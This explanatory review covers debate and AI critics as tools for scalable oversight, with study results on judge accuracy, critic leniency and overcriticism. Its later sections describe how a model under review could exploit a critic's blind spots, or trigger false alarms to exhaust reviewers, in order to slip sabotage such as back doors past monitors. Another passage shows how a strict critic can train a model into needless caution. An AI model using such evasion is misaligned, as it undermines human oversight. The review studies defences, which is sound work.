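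A toy experiment in the same paper suggests that objections should be specific. Two programs could see a handwritten digit, and the judge could see only six of its pixels, which the programs took turns choosing. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when its opponent had to name the false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when its opponent could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit. A critic that says only that "the logic is wrong", the most common false complaint in Jin and Chen's tests, is similarly free to change what it is claiming.

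Debate works only if the judge can assess the point on which it ends and is willing to give up a belief that the debate has refuted. The judge's opinion must also settle, because if every statement swings it, the result depends on who speaks last. Irving and colleagues suggest testing for this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

The two sides must also be about equally capable, or the stronger one could make false objections that the weaker one can't refute. Using the same model for both sides mostly solves this, though speaking first or second may still be an advantage. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying, because two models that have both become honest might lose the ability to expose lies, and lying would then start to win again.

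### Objections that are too long to check

A judge doesn't have to understand a whole argument if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one small step. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages. The critic says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, and the debate continues until it reaches a single inference that the judge can check. Because the critic has named that lemma as the first mistake, it can't move on to another when its objection fails. A rule like this would restrain a critic that tends to list many doubtful faults.

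Narrowing the debate only works if the honest side can find the false step. A critic may make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose an objection has 100 steps and one is false. If the defender can't tell which one and may challenge only one, it has a 1% chance of choosing correctly. The defender can therefore lose the debate even if it has good reason to think the objection is wrong.

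Researchers have made some theoretical progress on reducing the work an honest debater must do. The original theory assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest debater can win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. Later work by the same researchers addresses obfuscated arguments directly. These results concern formal models of debate, and they leave open whether a person could follow a real dispute about a large piece of software.

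### A test with weak judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. The author and the critic then made two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the author's defense.

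The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

Adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge wrongly accepted 7 to 10 fewer solutions in every 100, and its wrong rejections hardly changed.

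The next table shows the critics' own errors. Elasky and colleagues report them as shares of all solutions, from which these rates are calculated.

| Critic and task | Right solutions it objected to | Wrong solutions it approved | Objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 1% | 22% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 3% | 51% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 4% | 53% | 83% |
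| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 5% | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16% | 37% | 67% |

All five critics were too lenient, with a criterion c of about 0.3 to 1.0, which indicates a lean towards approval. Their objections were fairly good evidence of a fault, but their approvals were less reliable. For example, 24 of the 94 solutions that Claude Opus 4.6 approved were wrong. These results count against treating overcriticism as the main danger in oversight, at least for tasks with a definite right answer.

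The instructions probably contributed to the leniency. In a published transcript from the code tests, the critic is told to agree with a reasonable solution and warned that it will lose if it objects to one the judge finds correct. Jin and Chen's longest prompt had nearly the opposite effect on GPT-4o. The critic was also the same model as the author and probably shared many of its misunderstandings. In at least 85% of the missed faults that a reviewing model examined, the critic had accepted the author's approach to the problem.

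### The replies made little difference

Refutations had little effect in this test, although debate is supposed to work because one side can refute the other's false claims. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether or not it saw the speeches that followed the critic's opening. Nearly all the benefit came from that opening, a single independent criticism.

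For the pair with the most overcritical critic, Qwen3.5-35B, the extra speeches made the judge more lenient but not more accurate. They cut its wrong rejections from 11.4% to 7.5% of all solutions but raised its wrong acceptances from 11.1% to 14.9%. The replies seem to have led the judge to dismiss true objections about as often as false ones.

Critics sometimes maintain an objection after the other side refutes it. In one code debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, failed to reduce a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The author pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the trace. In a puzzle debate, the critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the author's grid as a 7, and kept that reading even after the author quoted the row again. Elasky and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how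 often this happens.

The critic seems to have helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss-20B judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It once dismissed a real bug by citing a special case that the program didn't contain. A judge that stops checking when it has a critic would offer little protection against invented faults. The two conditions are still a hypothesis, though, because they are based on only five pairs of models.

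The judge can be overcritical too. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. The judge had instructions to distrust the author's defence and trace the code itself. Simpler instructions made the same judge perform much better when it had no critic, and the benefit of adding one fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Part of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from the original instructions, which had worsened the judge's performance without a critic.

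A one-sided defence usually made the puzzle judges more lenient. Adding the author's speeches reduced Claude Opus 4.5's wrong rejections from 21.0% of solutions to 2.5%, but increased its wrong acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%. In the restaurant experiment, by contrast, accounts of checking had made the overseers harsher.

### When critics check critics

A second critic can undo much of the harm from an overcritical first one by dismissing its false objections. For the critic that makes 19 true objections and 48 false ones in 100 answers, a second critic that dismisses 90% of the false ones would leave about five. The benefit also depends on how many true objections the second critic dismisses.

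| Second critic | True objections left | False objections left | Wrong answers with no objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 48 | 1 |
| Dismisses 10% of true objections | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Dismisses 60% of true objections | 8 | 5 | 12 |

In the last row the second critic is itself overcritical, and more than half of the wrong answers now pass without an objection. Its false positives reject valid objections from the first critic, so wrong answers are missed. If the first critic trains on the second one's verdicts, it may also learn that objections are rarely rewarded.

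A second critic may easily overlook an invented fault when the work really is faulty for another reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by giving models a program and an argument about whether it was correct, and asking them to assess the argument. The best model scored an F1 of 0.97 at recognising arguments that reached the wrong verdict. But on about 300 arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, it identified the problem in only 40% of cases, against a human baseline of 26%. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some answers marked as failures may have been reasonable.

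### What a fair test needs

*FindTheFlaws* is mainly a collection of test material. Recchia and colleagues argue that studies of oversight need both long solutions that experts have verified as correct and flawed solutions in which experts have identified the error. Researchers can then measure false positives and correct verdicts given for the wrong reasons.

The collection covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The science set has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level questions. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at classifying these solutions, but worse at naming the error.

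The models in the published tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, though the test material is still useful. People or models wrote many of the flaws on purpose, and these may differ from the mistakes of a model trying to deceive its judge. The main scores also combine false positives and missed flaws in one figure, so anyone studying overcriticism would have to calculate the false positive rate separately.

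Tests that experts haven't carefully checked can reward false criticism. Elasky and colleagues used models to examine BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and flagged problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of every day in a date range, including both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days, but the hidden test required nine. A critic that objected to a ten-day answer would be marked correct, even though the program followed the description.

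### Can a weak critic supervise a stronger model?

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the stronger model revised it. The critic only had to suggest a useful direction for revision, without solving the problem or giving a verdict.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the stronger model's accuracy on one attempt rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%. Jin and colleagues didn't include a comparison in which the model revised its answers without a criticism, so some of these gains may come from having a second try.

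They also tested the effect of bad criticism. Where possible, they picked a criticism that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it on other answers to the same question. The figures below are the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts.

| Criticism before revising | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 74.8% | 72.3% |
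| A new one for each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| The most harmful one, reused | 68.2% | 81.6% |

Misleading criticism hurt results on the science questions, but results on the instructions clearly improved even with the worst criticisms. The measure also misses some of the harm, because the score doesn't change when a criticism makes one right answer wrong but another of the four attempts is still right.

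The team therefore kept a criticism for training only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check found the criticism relevant and useful. The model then learned to answer as if it had seen the criticism, so that it could later work without a critic.

The filter depends on knowing which answers are correct, so it is hard to apply where scalable oversight matters most, because nobody has a reliable answer key. It also tests whether a criticism did harm rather than whether it was true. If a false objection doesn't change the stronger model's correct answer, it passes the first check and only the second can remove it. A true objection fails if the model doesn't make use of it.

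The training results are encouraging for instruction following, where average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. They are weaker for science, where average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The last round still had the best result for eight attempts, 76.9%.

### Should critics be stricter in training?

Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitivity in a critic used for training, but not in one that reviews for people. They add that a critic used for training can have extra information about the task, whereas one that reviews for people often has to guess what a programmer intended.

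Elasky and colleagues give another reason to prefer strict grading during training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The training experiments described earlier only partly support this, because harsh graders also did harm.

But Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a critic may become overly cautious or stylised. This could happen even if the critic nearly always catches wrong answers. Suppose it wrongly rejects half of the correct programs without needless input checks, but only 10% of those with them. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, correct programs average 0.5 without the checks and 0.9 with them. The model would then learn to add needless checks as well as to write correct programs.

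So it matters whether the false objections follow a pattern, and the evidence suggests they do. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs, for example, it was nearly always over harmless details such as conventional omissions. A model trained with that grader would probably learn to spell out every step. That might be tolerable in a proof, but the equivalent in ordinary answers might be a warning attached to every claim, which would be tiresome.

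The argument for different operating points seems sound, but "over-sensitive" is too broad a description of what is acceptable in training. Developers could compare the rewards for correct answers written in different styles, and fix the critic if it consistently scores timid answers higher. Trębacz and colleagues support both the argument and the warning with reasoning and experience rather than a controlled comparison, so nobody knows how strict a training critic can be before timid answers become a problem.

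### When the fault is a safety failure

Missing a fault can do far more harm than raising a false alarm, such as when an AI agent has hidden a back door in a company's code. In the example with 20% wrong answers, even the critic that objects to 60% of the right ones is worth following if wrongly accepting an answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. An answer that this critic objects to has a 28% chance of being wrong, which is a strong reason not to merge a change if the fault could be a back door.

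Serious failures are usually much rarer than 20%, though, which makes the drawbacks of strictness worse. Suppose 10 of 10,000 code changes contain sabotage. The table uses two of the operating points given at the start, both from the same critic at different thresholds.

| Setting | Sabotage caught | Sabotage missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 10% false positive rate | 8 | 2 | about 1,000 |
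| 94% recall, 29% false positive rate | 9.4 | 0.6 | about 2,900 |

The stricter setting adds about 1,360 false alarms for each extra act of sabotage it catches. At 15 minutes per alarm, that is around 340 hours of work. A company would gladly spend that time to keep an attacker out of its customers' data, but not to prevent an ordinary bug.

That calculation assumes that people check the 2,900th alarm as carefully as the first. If the extra alarms make them 15% less likely to recognise real sabotage, the stricter setting catches no more sabotage than the other setting. None of these studies measured how fast attention declines in this kind of work, and that rate could easily determine which setting is safer.

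Misses have a further disadvantage if the model under review is trying to cause harm, because it can look for the kinds of fault that the critic overlooks and use them repeatedly. The miss rate on ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate on sabotage. False alarms on honest work don't carry this risk, although a hostile model could deliberately trigger some to exhaust the people checking them. Trębacz and colleagues add that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which makes each miss more dangerous.

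Irving and colleagues similarly regard an honest admission of ignorance as a fine outcome of a failed debate, and a successful lie as a potentially disastrous one. People could apply that distinction if a critic could say "I can't tell whether this is safe" instead of having to invent a fault or approve the work. They could then hold back a doubtful change without wasting time on a bug that doesn't exist.
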